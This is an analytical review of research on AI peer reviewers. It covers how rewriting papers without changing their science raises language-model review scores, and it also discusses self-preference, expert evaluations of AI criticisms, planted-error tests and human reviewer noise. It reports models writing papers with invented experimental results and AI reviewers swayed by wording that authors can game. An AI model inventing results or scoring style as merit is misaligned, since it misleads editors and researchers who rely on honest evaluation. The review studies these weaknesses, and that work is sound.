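Yang and colleagues' main example is a paper that proposes a measure of how well software preserves information when it reduces data with many variables to a few dimensions. The paper tests the measure with five reduction methods on two datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first gave it a rating of 3, with 2 out of 4 each for soundness, presentation and contribution. After the rewrite, it gave the paper a 6, with 3 out of 4 on each of the other scores, although the datasets, methods and numerical results were the same.

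The first review listed six weaknesses:

| Criticism | What the rewrite added | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Only two datasets | A description of them as complementary | Milder criticism, and praise for the same datasets |
| No comparison with other measures based on information theory | A reason why one such comparison is impractical | Milder criticism that mentions the reason |
| Theory not rigorous | A formal proposition that restates a known result | Milder criticism that asks for deeper theory |
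| No analysis of computational complexity | Such an analysis | No criticism |
| Results so close to an existing measure's that the new one may add little | An argument that the two measures complement each other | No criticism |
| No clear guidance for users | More discussion, including admitted limitations | Praise for practical usefulness |

According to Yang and colleagues, the AI reviewer treats a problem as solved when the paper only appears to have addressed it. Their best evidence is that the second review copied language from the rewrite. Both called the paper the first of its kind, and both used the phrase "complementary data regimes", which a reviewer would be unlikely to come up with independently.

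Other changes in the praise are weaker evidence that the rewriting had an effect. The first review only noted that the paper compared five methods, while the second praised its "comprehensive experimental validation". But Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often uses stock phrases. For example, "comprehensive experimental evaluation across multiple" appeared in its reviews of 15% of their 60 papers. Similar praise could appear in a second review even if the paper hadn't been rewritten.

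The table also makes the reviewer look more sensible than Yang and colleagues suggest. The reviewer kept all three criticisms that called for new experiments or mathematics. Of the three it dropped, two were about missing analysis or guidance, which an author can supply in writing. Dropping the third is harder to defend, because no argument can change how closely two measures agree, although a good one might show that the agreement is harmless. Doubling the rating is even harder to defend, because the paper still lacked the datasets, comparisons and theory the reviewer had asked for.

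The second review raised two new criticisms, both of which the rewrite had mentioned among the paper's limitations. This fits earlier work, cited in another study of AI reviewers, in which the reviewers gave too much weight to limitations that authors had disclosed. AI reviewers may therefore repeat the weaknesses a paper admits as well as the strengths it claims. That would help explain why heavy hedging lowers scores, since it gives the reviewer more doubts to repeat.

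Copying a phrase doesn't prove that the phrase raised the rating. Human reviewers borrow a paper's words too. In the review forms that Yang's and Baumann's teams used, the rating comes after the strengths and weaknesses, so copied praise could push it up. But the model might also have formed a favourable view while reading, then used the paper's phrases to express it.

To separate these possibilities, researchers could stop the model before it gives a rating, replace the copied phrases with neutral ones, and let it continue. If the rating fell, the copied phrases would be part of the cause. Asking for the rating before the written review would be a simpler but rougher test.

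### When a criticism disappears

If AI reviewers can't tell whether a paper has solved a problem or only discussed it, they should often drop criticisms that still apply. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *LLM-REval*. They built a simulation in which language models write papers, review them and revise the rejected ones.

The team looked at 22 model-written papers that had been revised in response to AI reviews. After the revision, 117 of the original criticisms no longer appeared. Two researchers compared the relevant passages for each one, and in 81 cases (69%) both judged the revision an improvement.

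Most of the dropped criticisms were about passages that both readers thought had improved, but 36 were not. Chance may explain some of those, because an AI reviewer won't list exactly the same points twice even for an unchanged paper. A control in which the AI reviewed the same unrevised papers twice would have shown how many.

The 69% may also be too high, because the readers were members of the research team and knew which version was the revision. The papers reported experiments that nobody had run, so a passage could improve only in its writing. Even so, the result suggests that AI reviewers usually had some reason in the text for dropping a criticism.

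### Self-preference

AI reviewers might also give a rewritten paper a higher score because a language model rewrote it. Li, Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred their own answers to those of people or other models. In peer review, this would give an advantage to authors who rewrite with the same model the reviewer uses, whatever changes they ask for.

*LLM-REval* appears to show such a preference. The team collected 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics. For each, a system built on two DeepSeek models took the paper's keywords, searched the literature, came up with an idea and wrote a new paper. Another DeepSeek system then simulated the review process, with three reviewers, an author reply, revised scores and an area chair. It accepted papers whose scores averaged at least 6.

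| | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |
| Scored higher than its counterpart with the same keywords | 26% | 66% |

The average scores differ by only 0.28 points before rounding, but this has a large effect on acceptance because the two averages lie on either side of the threshold and many papers score close to it.

But differences in content could explain the whole gap. The two papers in a pair share keywords, but not ideas, methods or results. The writing system predicted its results because real experiments would have been slow and difficult to automate. A model that makes up its results can report a clear improvement every time, while researchers have to report what they found. If the reviewer believed the results, it may have preferred the model-written papers for their better results rather than their style.

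The team had 13 readers with graduate training in computer science, three of them co-authors, judge which paper was better in each of 15 pairs. Two readers judged each pair without being told which paper came from a model. They preferred the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the model-written one 33.3% of the time, and called it a tie 10% of the time.

The readers favoured the human-written paper in 17 judgements and the model-written one in 10, a split that could easily arise by chance if they had no preference. It does show that they disagreed with the AI reviewer, which had scored the model-written paper higher in all of these pairs. However, the team had chosen the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps. If the AI reviewer's scores contain errors, those errors should be unusually large in these pairs, so people might agree with it more often on the other 85. On the other hand, the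 team removed the figures and appendices from the human-written papers, which probably made them look weaker.

A better test keeps a paper's content the same and changes only who wrote the sentences. Li, Gu and colleagues had a language model polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, with instructions to preserve the content. After the model polished 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This 0.25-point increase is nearly as large as the gap in average scores between human-written and model-written papers.

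Before polishing, the papers scored below the average for all human-written papers, so unusually harsh first reviews might explain some of the increase. But scores rose with the share of the text the model had polished, which luck alone wouldn't explain. The bigger uncertainty is whether polishing made the papers clearer or their claims stronger, since people did not rate the polished versions.

The team attributes the preference to features of model-written prose, such as a more varied vocabulary. Across all 200 papers, more varied vocabulary correlated with higher scores (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match). But the model-written papers had both higher scores and more varied vocabulary, so combining the two groups would produce such a correlation even if vocabulary had no effect. Linguistic complexity also had almost no effect in Li, Wang and colleagues' experiment, which counts against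 this explanation, at least for newer models.

### Does a model prefer its own text?

Even if AI reviewers prefer model-written text, they may not prefer their own. Self-preference predicts that DeepSeek should favour these papers more than other reviewers do, because DeepSeek models wrote them. On three of the ten topics, the team also tried reviewers from other companies:

| Reviewer | Human-written | Model-written | Gap |
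|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 5.99 | 6.17 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.91 | 6.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 5.86 | 6.21 | 0.35 |

Gemini had the largest gap. With about 30 papers of each kind, the differences between reviewers could be due to chance, but they don't support self-preference in the strict sense. A general preference for model-written prose, or for invented results, would fit the table better.

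The larger gains that Baumann and colleagues found with GPT reviewers don't settle the question, because GPT models did all the rewriting.

Yang and colleagues paired every rewriter with every reviewer, and each of the three reviewer models gave its largest score gain to its own rewrites. But those rewrites had also been selected over several rounds using that reviewer's ratings. Two of the three leads were only 0.13 points, which means little in so small a sample.

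But in *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu and colleagues' 2026 experiment on confident and cautious wording, Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewrites, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated even the confident ones slightly below the originals. A strong preference for Claude's prose should have raised the rewrites' scores. The deleted references to appendices may have hidden a small preference, but a large one seems unlikely in that setting.

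To isolate self-preference, several models would each need to rewrite the same papers once, under the same instructions and without feedback, and then rate all the versions. Self-preference would appear as an extra gain when the reviewer and rewriter belong to the same model family, beyond what the rewriter's overall quality and the reviewer's usual scoring level explain. Until someone runs this test, self-preference remains a possible contributor to the gains from rewriting, but there is little direct evidence for it.

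### Wording in place of evidence

An AI reviewer can judge a paper only by its text, which can mislead it. In *LLM-REval*, the simulated review process accepted 78 papers whose experiments had never taken place. Human readers with the same text have the same problem, and those in the study preferred a paper with invented results in a third of their judgements.

This limitation explains how a reviewer can be wrong about the evidence, but not why the same evidence would score higher when described differently. That would happen only if the model also used the wording as a clue to the quality of the work.

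An AI reviewer may mistake framing for merit because wording and quality probably go together in ordinary papers. Researchers with strong results usually state them firmly, and those with weak results tend to hedge. A model trained on many papers and reviews could learn this connection and often be right. Presentation-only rewriting would then mislead it by changing the wording without changing the quality. This explanation fits the effects of hedging and evidence framing well, but it is still a conjecture.

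If it is correct, wording should matter most where a reader can't easily judge the evidence, and least where a gap is obvious. The two-dataset paper partly fits this, since the criticisms about missing experiments survived. Yang and colleagues also report how much praise and criticism changed, on average, in rounds that included a given edit:

| Edit | Change in praise | Change in criticism |
|---|---|---|
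| Expanding the discussion of results | +2.63 | −1.98 |
| Repositioning the related work | +2.36 | −1.42 |
| Reframing the abstract | +2.11 | −1.10 |
| Strengthening the list of contributions | +1.96 | −0.88 |
| Removing self-deprecating words | +1.66 | −0.87 |

Rewriting rounds that expanded the discussion softened criticism more than twice as much as rounds that removed self-deprecating words. This suggests that AI reviewers respond to arguments about the results as well as to tone. But the system often combined these edits, so their separate effects are uncertain.

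Li, Gu and colleagues propose that negative language is another misleading clue. Human-written papers received lower scores when their abstracts contained more words such as "bias", "risk" and "limitation", while model-written papers received higher scores. The team concludes that AI reviewers undervalue research on critical topics when its authors frame it negatively.

The evidence for a penalty on negative framing is weak. The word list also includes ordinary technical terms such as "sparsity" and "sensitivity", so it doesn't identify critical research very well. The team reports that human-written abstracts with more of these words had a more positive tone overall, which is hard to reconcile with such a penalty.

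The team also cites as evidence the human-written papers, about 5% of the total, that never reached the threshold even after five rounds of revision. Human reviewers had given these papers about 5 out of 10, and ICLR had accepted one of them. But DeepSeek's average score for the original versions was 5.49, so the AI reviewer scored them no lower than people had.

### Training and model internals

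None of this evidence shows how a preference for certain wording arises inside a model. Yang and colleagues, Li, Gu and colleagues, and Baumann and colleagues all infer causes from the papers they gave the models and the reviews they got back. They didn't compare models before and after a stage of training, or examine a model's internal activity. Yang and colleagues call the weakness structural because it appears in three models and under three conferences' review forms. This shows that the weakness is common, but the models could share it for different reasons.

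The mistake may come from the stage of training in which developers reward a model for answers that people like. This could make the model too ready to agree with whatever it reads, including an author's view of their own paper. If so, the model from before that stage should give closer scores to confident and cautious versions of the same paper. That earlier model may not follow a review form reliably, so researchers would have to compare the probabilities it assigns to different ratings.

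If the preference comes from the link between wording and quality in the training text, breaking that link should weaken the preference. Researchers could train a reviewer on papers in which strong and weak results each appear with both confident and cautious wording. Wording should then affect its scores less, but it should still score strong results above weak ones.

Studying a model's internals would be more direct. Researchers could look for a pattern of internal activity that tracks how confidently a passage is worded, then strengthen or weaken that pattern while the model processes an unchanged paper. If the rating changed with the pattern, the model would be using confident wording itself as a sign of merit. Otherwise, rewriting would have to work in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model interprets the results.

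## Do AI review scores track scientific quality?

Rewriting can raise an AI reviewer's score without improving the science, but the score could still separate good papers from bad ones most of the time. People often confuse three claims about AI reviewers: that they write useful comments, that their scores agree with human scores, and that their scores measure research quality. Evidence for one doesn't establish the next. An AI reviewer can suggest five sensible improvements to a paper that deserves a 4 and still give it an 8, and an AI reviewer and a human can both give a paper a 7 because its abstract sounds confident.

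### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest test of AI comments took place at AAAI's 2026 conference, where each of the 22,977 main-track papers in full review received one review labelled as AI-generated. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes the system. A language model examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could search the web for related work and run code to check mathematics. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The whole process cost less than a dollar per paper.

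The pilot's AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations because AAAI had ruled out numerical ratings and automated decisions, so the pilot provides evidence only about AI comments.

Authors and committee members could fill in a survey about any review, human or AI, and the team received 5,834 responses. Respondents marked their agreement with statements about the review on a scale from −2 to +2. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table shows the differences that Biswas and colleagues report in their text, with positive numbers in favour of AI:

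| Criterion | Difference between AI and human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points not previously considered | +0.61 |
| Suggests improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoids wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoids technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Avoids overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

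The survey measures what people thought of the reviews, not whether the reviews were correct. Respondents knew which reviews were AI-generated and chose whether to take part. Authors favoured AI more strongly than committee members did, possibly because human reviews came with ratings that could lead to rejection and AI reviews didn't. Disappointment with those ratings can't fully explain the preference, though, since authors whose papers were accepted also found the AI reviews more thorough.

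About 49% of committee members agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. In the written comments, the most common complaint specific to the pilot was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact. These qualities weigh heavily in an Overall rating, so a reviewer that is good at finding technical errors may still be bad at scoring.

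### Experts judge one criticism at a time

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had scientists check individual criticisms instead of giving an impression of the whole review. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who studied ICML's policies.) The study used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with their published human reviews. Three AI reviewers read the pre-review manuscripts and could also open supplementary files and code and search the web.

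Forty-five scientists with matching expertise then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They judged whether each criticism was correct, rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and judged whether those that were at least marginally significant came with enough evidence. A criticism was "fully positive" if it got the highest mark on all three. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

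| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. GPT-5.2's lead over the best human in fully positive criticisms was statistically significant, while the other two roughly tied with the best human.

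However, these figures are shares, and the AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made almost nine on average. A reviewer limited to five criticisms will leave out the trivial ones, which raises the share of important ones. Kim, Yoon and colleagues consider the limit a stricter test for AI, but it may well have helped the AI reviewers.

In total, the scientists gave full marks 544 times to criticisms by the top-rated humans and 259 times to criticisms by GPT-5.2. (Both totals count some criticisms twice, because two scientists rated them.) An author would have received about twice as many fully useful criticisms from the best human reviewer as from GPT-5.2. Criticisms by the lowest-rated humans received full marks 244 times, nearly as many as GPT-5.2's.

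The evidence measure also favours the AI reviewers, because the team told them to support every criticism with quotations. The AI reviewers did best on significance, but the experts agreed least on that measure. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they chose the same level of significance only 60% of the time, whereas they agreed on correctness 86% of the time.

The study also found that AI and human reviewers often made different criticisms of the same part of a paper. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on the same part as 83% of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46% of cases. An AI panel and a human panel could therefore both recommend rejection while asking the authors to fix quite different things.

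About 21% of criticisms were similar between two AI reviewers, compared with 3% between two humans, so three AI reviewers provide fewer than three independent opinions. The AI reviewers also had 16 recurring weaknesses that humans didn't share. Most of their incorrect criticisms came from limited knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of content across long documents, and treating minor issues as serious.

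### The claim that AI reviews beat the best human ones

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make the strongest claim for AI comments. They used 124 papers that academics had submitted to rapidPeer, a service founded at Harvard that pays outside experts to review drafts before journal submission. Its reviews are probably better than usual, since 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality.

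King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review each paper under two conditions. In one, the model received the manuscript and the same guidelines as the human reviewers. In the other, it received instructions written for AI and could search the web. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI reviews with the 134 human reviews, without being told which were which.

According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review to the human one in every pair. Three former journal editors compared 10 randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas assessed, including methods, theory and sources. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews made incorrect claims about a third as often as human reviews and cited no invented sources.

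The editors' judgements are the most convincing evidence, but they are few. If each editor judged all 10 pairs, 87% corresponds to 26 of 30 judgements. Treating these as independent gives a 95% range of about 70% to 95%, but three opinions on the same pair aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. AI probably did better with these editors, but the sample is too small to show that it dominates in every field.

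The 100% result depends on an AI judge, which could prefer AI prose. To address this, King and Worthington chose a judge from a different model family, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and compared the reviews' claims with the manuscripts. The comparison can catch a misread table, but a claim can fit the manuscript and still be wrong about the field. This may partly explain why their AI reviews were more accurate than the human ones, while Kim, Yoon and colleagues found AI reviews less accurate than the best human's. Another reason may be that Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than any of the AI reviewers in the *Nature* study.

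The definition of a good review also matters. RapidPeer asks for comprehensive, constructive suggestions and tells reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a journal's standard. These instructions suit a model, which can keep generating suggestions indefinitely. King and Worthington did not measure whether the suggestions led to better papers. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, finds their work substantial and interesting but thinks it doesn't support its headline claims.

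King and Worthington cite earlier comparisons of AI and human reviews, with mixed results. Human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. On balance, AI comments are often useful and sometimes better than human ones, especially when they come from newer models, but none of these studies tested a score.

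### Measures of review quality also react to wording

Researchers increasingly use language models to grade reviews, and these grades can have the same weakness as grades for papers. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tests this with 674 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS and six AI rewrites of each, designed to keep every judgement and argument. People compared 50 pairs of originals and rewrites, and in 94% of their assessments they judged that both versions gave the author equivalent feedback.

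The team had GPT-5-mini score all versions on 29 measures from four earlier projects. These measures are supposed to assess content, such as the depth of the analysis or whether an author can act on the advice. Scores changed by a statistically significant amount on 23 of the 29 measures. Only seven passed a test of robustness, which required the average change to be reliably smaller than a fifth of the standard deviation of the changes. (One measure is in both groups because its scores changed reliably but very little.)

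The count of 23 may make the problem look somewhat bigger than it is. The team treated the six rewrites of each review as independent, and with more than 4,000 comparisons even a tiny change can be statistically significant. But some changes were large. The comprehensiveness score rose by 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 5, nearly one standard deviation of the changes. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as a second judge gave the same classification for 24 of the 29 measures.

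Polishing raised some scores but lowered those on one set of measures, which compares each review with a human-written one. On these, analytical depth fell by 1.19 points out of 10. Comparisons of AI and human reviews can therefore be biased in either direction, depending on the measure. The robust measures mostly covered concrete things, such as how many insights a review contains or whether it criticises the methods. Counting correct criticisms, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues did with human experts, is therefore safer than asking a model which review is better overall.

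### Do AI and human scores agree?

In Baumann and colleagues' sample of 60 ICLR papers, the correlation between AI and human scores was only 0.15, where 0 would mean no linear relationship. The AI reviewers' scores correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.49.

Human reviewers' scores correlate with each other about as weakly as the 0.15 reported for AI. Hatzel and colleagues quote correlations from the same work of 0.137 between human reviewers in a subsample and 0.180 across all ICLR reviews. If the AI correlation was measured against individual human reviews, an AI reviewer predicts one person's score about as well as another person does. If it was measured against the average of several reviews, the AI does worse than that, because averages contain less noise and are easier to predict.

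Noise in human scores also limits how high the AI figure could go. Suppose each human score is the consensus view of the paper plus independent noise, and two human scores correlate at ρ. An AI that knew the consensus perfectly would then correlate with a single human score at

√ρ.

With ρ between 0.137 and 0.180, disagreement among humans caps the correlation at 0.37 to 0.42. The measured 0.15 is well below that, so human disagreement doesn't fully explain the low correlation. But with only 60 papers, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% range runs from about −0.1 to 0.4.

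The high agreement between AI reviewers may come from detecting real merits and flaws that people overlook, or from shared preferences that have nothing to do with merit. The correlation doesn't show which. In either case, a second AI score adds less information than it seems to, so an editor shouldn't treat two matching AI scores as independent confirmation.

### Predicting the final decision

Baumann and colleagues also tested whether scores predict acceptance. They used 8,015 ICLR papers that had at least one human review and at least one review that Pangram's detector labelled AI-generated, and calculated the AUC (area under the curve) for the scores from each kind of review. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counted as half.

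Suppose three accepted papers score 7, 6 and 5, and three rejected ones score 6, 4 and 3. Among the nine pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper scores higher in seven and ties in one. Counting the tie as half, the AUC is 7.5/9, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

For the real papers, the AUC for predicting acceptance decisions was 0.822 with human scores and 0.710 with AI scores. Both figures are partly circular because area chairs saw the human scores and the scores from the AI-labelled reviews before they decided. The test shows how closely decisions followed each kind of score, but it includes no independent measure of whether the accepted papers were better.

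The comparison is also uneven because most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is steadier. People may also have chosen some of the "AI" scores. The gap of 0.11 shows that the human scores were closer to the eventual decisions, but not how much better humans are at recognising good research.

### Why different measures of agreement disagree

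Neither correlation nor AUC measures how generous a reviewer is. If an AI added three points to every score, neither would change, but many more papers would pass a fixed threshold. In practice, human reviewers gave Baumann and colleagues' papers an average of 4.3, compared with 7.3 and 6.1 from the AI reviewers.

Average error, the typical distance between the AI score and the human one, does take generosity into account, but it has a different flaw. Hatzel and colleagues measured it for six models on their 984 papers, rated from 1 to 5, using five sets of instructions. They compared the models with a rule that gives every paper a 2.5, the rounded human average:

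| Reviewer | Average error, all instructions | Average error, best instructions | Correlation, all instructions | Correlation, best instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.246 | 0.381 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.385 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.239 | 0.353 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.10 | 1.21 | 0.180 | 0.292 |
| Always 2.5 | 0.68 | 0.68 | None | None |

Averaged over the five sets of instructions, all six models had a larger error than the rule that ignores the paper. For Llama, the instructions with the highest correlation raised it from 0.180 to 0.292 but also increased the error. The model ranked papers better, but its scores were further from the human average, so the best set of instructions depends on the measure.

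The team matched each paper's AI score with the closest human score, so its correlations aren't comparable to the lower 0.264 that Hatzel and colleagues found between human reviewers of the same paper. If two people gave a paper 2 and 4, an AI score of 2.5 would be compared with the 2 and a score of 3.5 with the 4, and the AI would look fairly accurate either way. The team also picked the best instructions after seeing the results.

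Rejected papers had only about one human review each, so there was hardly any choice of which review to match. On these papers, each model's average correlation across instructions was between 0.04 and 0.19. Some of this drop may be because rejected papers' scores vary less, which lowers correlations. Still, the low correlations suggest the AI reviewers were not very good at telling a nearly acceptable paper from a hopeless one.

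### Checking a score against journal rank

Agreement with human reviewers shows how well AI scores match human judgement, including its mistakes. Testing whether the scores measure quality requires another standard, such as where a paper is eventually published. The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality* describes a commercial system that scores the originality and validity of life science preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The system has scored more than 57,000 preprints without access to the authors' names or institutions.

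Its developers compared the scores of almost 3,000 preprints with the rank of the journals that later published them and found a positive correlation. However, some low-scoring papers appeared in high-ranking journals, and the reverse also occurred.

Journal rank is a weak standard for testing whether AI scores track scientific quality. Editors and reviewers choose the papers, so a correlation with journal rank is another form of agreement with human judgement. They may also favour confident writing, so the correlation could be partly due to style. JMIR reports that one critic, Booeshaghi, thinks the developers have failed to validate their claim to identify the top 1% of work more accurately than existing measures do. Booeshaghi ran the developers' white paper through the tool, which gave it 46 out of 100.

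### Planting errors in papers

Researchers can test AI review scores without having to define quality if they insert a serious error into a paper. The error makes the science worse, whatever experts thought of the original, and leaves the writing nearly the same, so a valid score should fall. A rewriting test does the opposite, changing the writing while keeping the science the same.

Biswas and colleagues did the first half of such a test. They took accepted papers from the previous year's AAAI conference and had a language model plant 783 flaws in them, one at a time. The table shows how often the review identified the flaw, according to a judge model. The "single prompt" reviewer read the paper once with one set of instructions, while the full system was the one AAAI used:

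| Type of flaw | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The single prompt, which is closer to the simple setups in most rewriting tests, missed more than half of the flaws. Both systems were worst at finding flaws of significance, which fits the survey complaints about big-picture judgement. But the test counts only whether a review mentions the planted flaw, not how many false criticisms it makes, so a review can score better by listing more weaknesses.

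In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) also took the severity of errors into account. They used a language model to map how the statements in a paper depend on one another, then planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers at different distances from the main claims. AI reviewers found fewer of the contradictions that were further from those claims. This is encouraging, because a reviewer with limited attention should check the most important claims most closely.

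Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. People judged that 34% of the 50 contradictions they read from Teo and colleagues' planted errors didn't fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences. An AI reviewer could notice the awkward fit instead of the scientific problem.

A medical preprint by a University of Southern California team, described in Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, reports much higher detection rates. The team extended a 2008 study in which 607 human reviewers read three clinical trial reports with planted flaws and found 27% of the flaws. Of 15 language models, the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, and the weakest found more than half.

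Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, considers the comparison with humans somewhat unfair, because a person may stop after finding one fatal flaw while a model keeps looking. Even without that comparison, 96% is impressive. The model is much newer than the AAAI system. Flaws in clinical trials are also more predictable than a hidden mistake in a new proof, because they are often of a standard kind, such as faulty randomisation, that a reviewer can look for in every trial.

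Other work is less favourable. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dycke and Gurevych in which AI reviewers did not reliably identify faulty scientific reasoning. The *LLM-REval* reviewers also accepted most of the papers with invented experiments.

### From finding an error to lowering the score

For a score to be valid, the reviewer has to find a paper's errors and give them enough weight. The AAAI system gave no ratings, so its results can't show whether a planted flaw would have lowered a paper's score. Teo and colleagues' benchmark measures whether a review identifies the contradiction, but a review can do that and still recommend acceptance. In Yang and colleagues' rewriting experiment, ratings sometimes rose despite harsher criticism.

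A direct test would score four versions of each paper: the original, a polished rewrite, a version with a serious flaw, and a polished version with the same flaw. If the flaw lowers the score by 1.5 points and polishing raises it by 1.2, the polished, flawed version could score 0.3 points below the original, which is within the random variation of many models' review scores. If the flaw lowers the score by four points, the same 1.2-point gain matters much less. We therefore can't judge how serious a gain from rewriting is without knowing how much the flaw lowers the score.

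### Why a score can agree with people and still be gameable

An AI reviewer can be gamed even if its scores correlate highly with human scores. Teo and colleagues report both findings for their own system. Its scores align strongly with human ones, but their tests also confirm that automated reviewers remain vulnerable to manipulation.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Each paper has a scientific quality Q and a strength of wording W, both measured in standard deviations. Suppose, for illustration, that Q and W have a correlation of 0.6 in ordinary papers. As an extreme case, the AI reviewer ignores the science and scores only the wording.

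This reviewer's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with quality. If human consensus is a good guide to quality, the reviewer would look very accurate in a validation study on ordinary papers. But an author who strengthens a paper's wording by one standard deviation raises its score by one standard deviation without changing the science. The correlation on unaltered papers can't show this, because nobody in the sample has changed W without changing Q. Real AI reviewers are better than this because they respond to some of the science, but the same problem affects whatever part of their score depends on wording.

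Average agreement can stay the same even when gaming is widespread. If every author rewrote and every paper gained 0.45 points, the ranking, the correlation and the AUC would not change. But if only some authors rewrite, they add variation to the scores that is unrelated to quality. For example, if a random half of authors strengthen their wording by 1.5 standard deviations, the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.6/√(1 + 0.25 × 1.5²) = 0.48.

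Hatzel and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. A validation study done before authors began optimising for AI reviewers can therefore become outdated even if the reviewer stays the same. The correlation would fall further if weak papers were rewritten more often than strong ones, which is likely, since authors with weak papers have more to gain from a higher score.

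## Are human reviewers harder to sway?

Human reviewers disagree with one another, have biases of their own, and read the same abstracts and conclusions that sway the models. Baumann and colleagues challenge their own position by asking why AI should be held to a higher standard if human review is so flawed. The answer depends on how much style sways people and whether reviewers of the same paper tend to make the same mistakes.

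### Two committees for the same paper

The best evidence on human inconsistency comes from NeurIPS, which has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit the 2014 experiment, which they ran as programme chairs. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report that the chairs of the 2021 conference repeated it on a larger scale. Reviewers in 2021 didn't know that a second committee had the same paper.

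| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees reached opposite decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected if committees had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About 50% | 50.6% |
| Expected if committees had decided at random | 75% | 77% |

The committees did better than chance, but not by much. Other reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The two committees still disagreed on only 23% of all papers, because most submissions were rejected by both.

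Some of this disagreement is harmless. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs and senior area chairs about the papers on which the two committees disagreed. In 48% of the answers, they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other one was right. If a near miss counts as agreement, the share of opposite decisions falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. But 24 papers got a unanimous yes from one committee and a unanimous no from the other. One committee also picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

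The 23% disagreement rate could be too low or too high. Beygelzimer and colleagues count as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, and excluding these raises the rate to 26.6%. But some authors replied only to the more favourable set of reviews, which probably made the two decisions more likely to differ.

A newer analysis, *The Review Lottery* (2026), estimates reviewing noise from ICLR's records for 2017 to 2025 instead of from duplicated papers. Its simulated committees of three disagree about as often as real committees did at NeurIPS in 2021, so the inconsistency doesn't seem limited to one conference.

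### How much of a score depends on the reviewer

Cortes and Lawrence also split the 2014 scores, which were on a 10-point scale, into three parts. The first is common to everyone who reviewed the paper (variance 1.28), the second is a reviewer's general harshness or generosity (0.24), and the third is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper (1.27). Once harshness is removed, about half of the variation in scores is opinion that other reviewers don't share.

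These figures make the case against human reviewers quite strong. Reviewers' harshness and personal opinion together have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which falls to 0.7 points for the mean of three independent reviews. A single automatic rewrite gained 0.45 points in Baumann and colleagues' test. Which three people review a paper can therefore easily affect its score more than the rewrite does.

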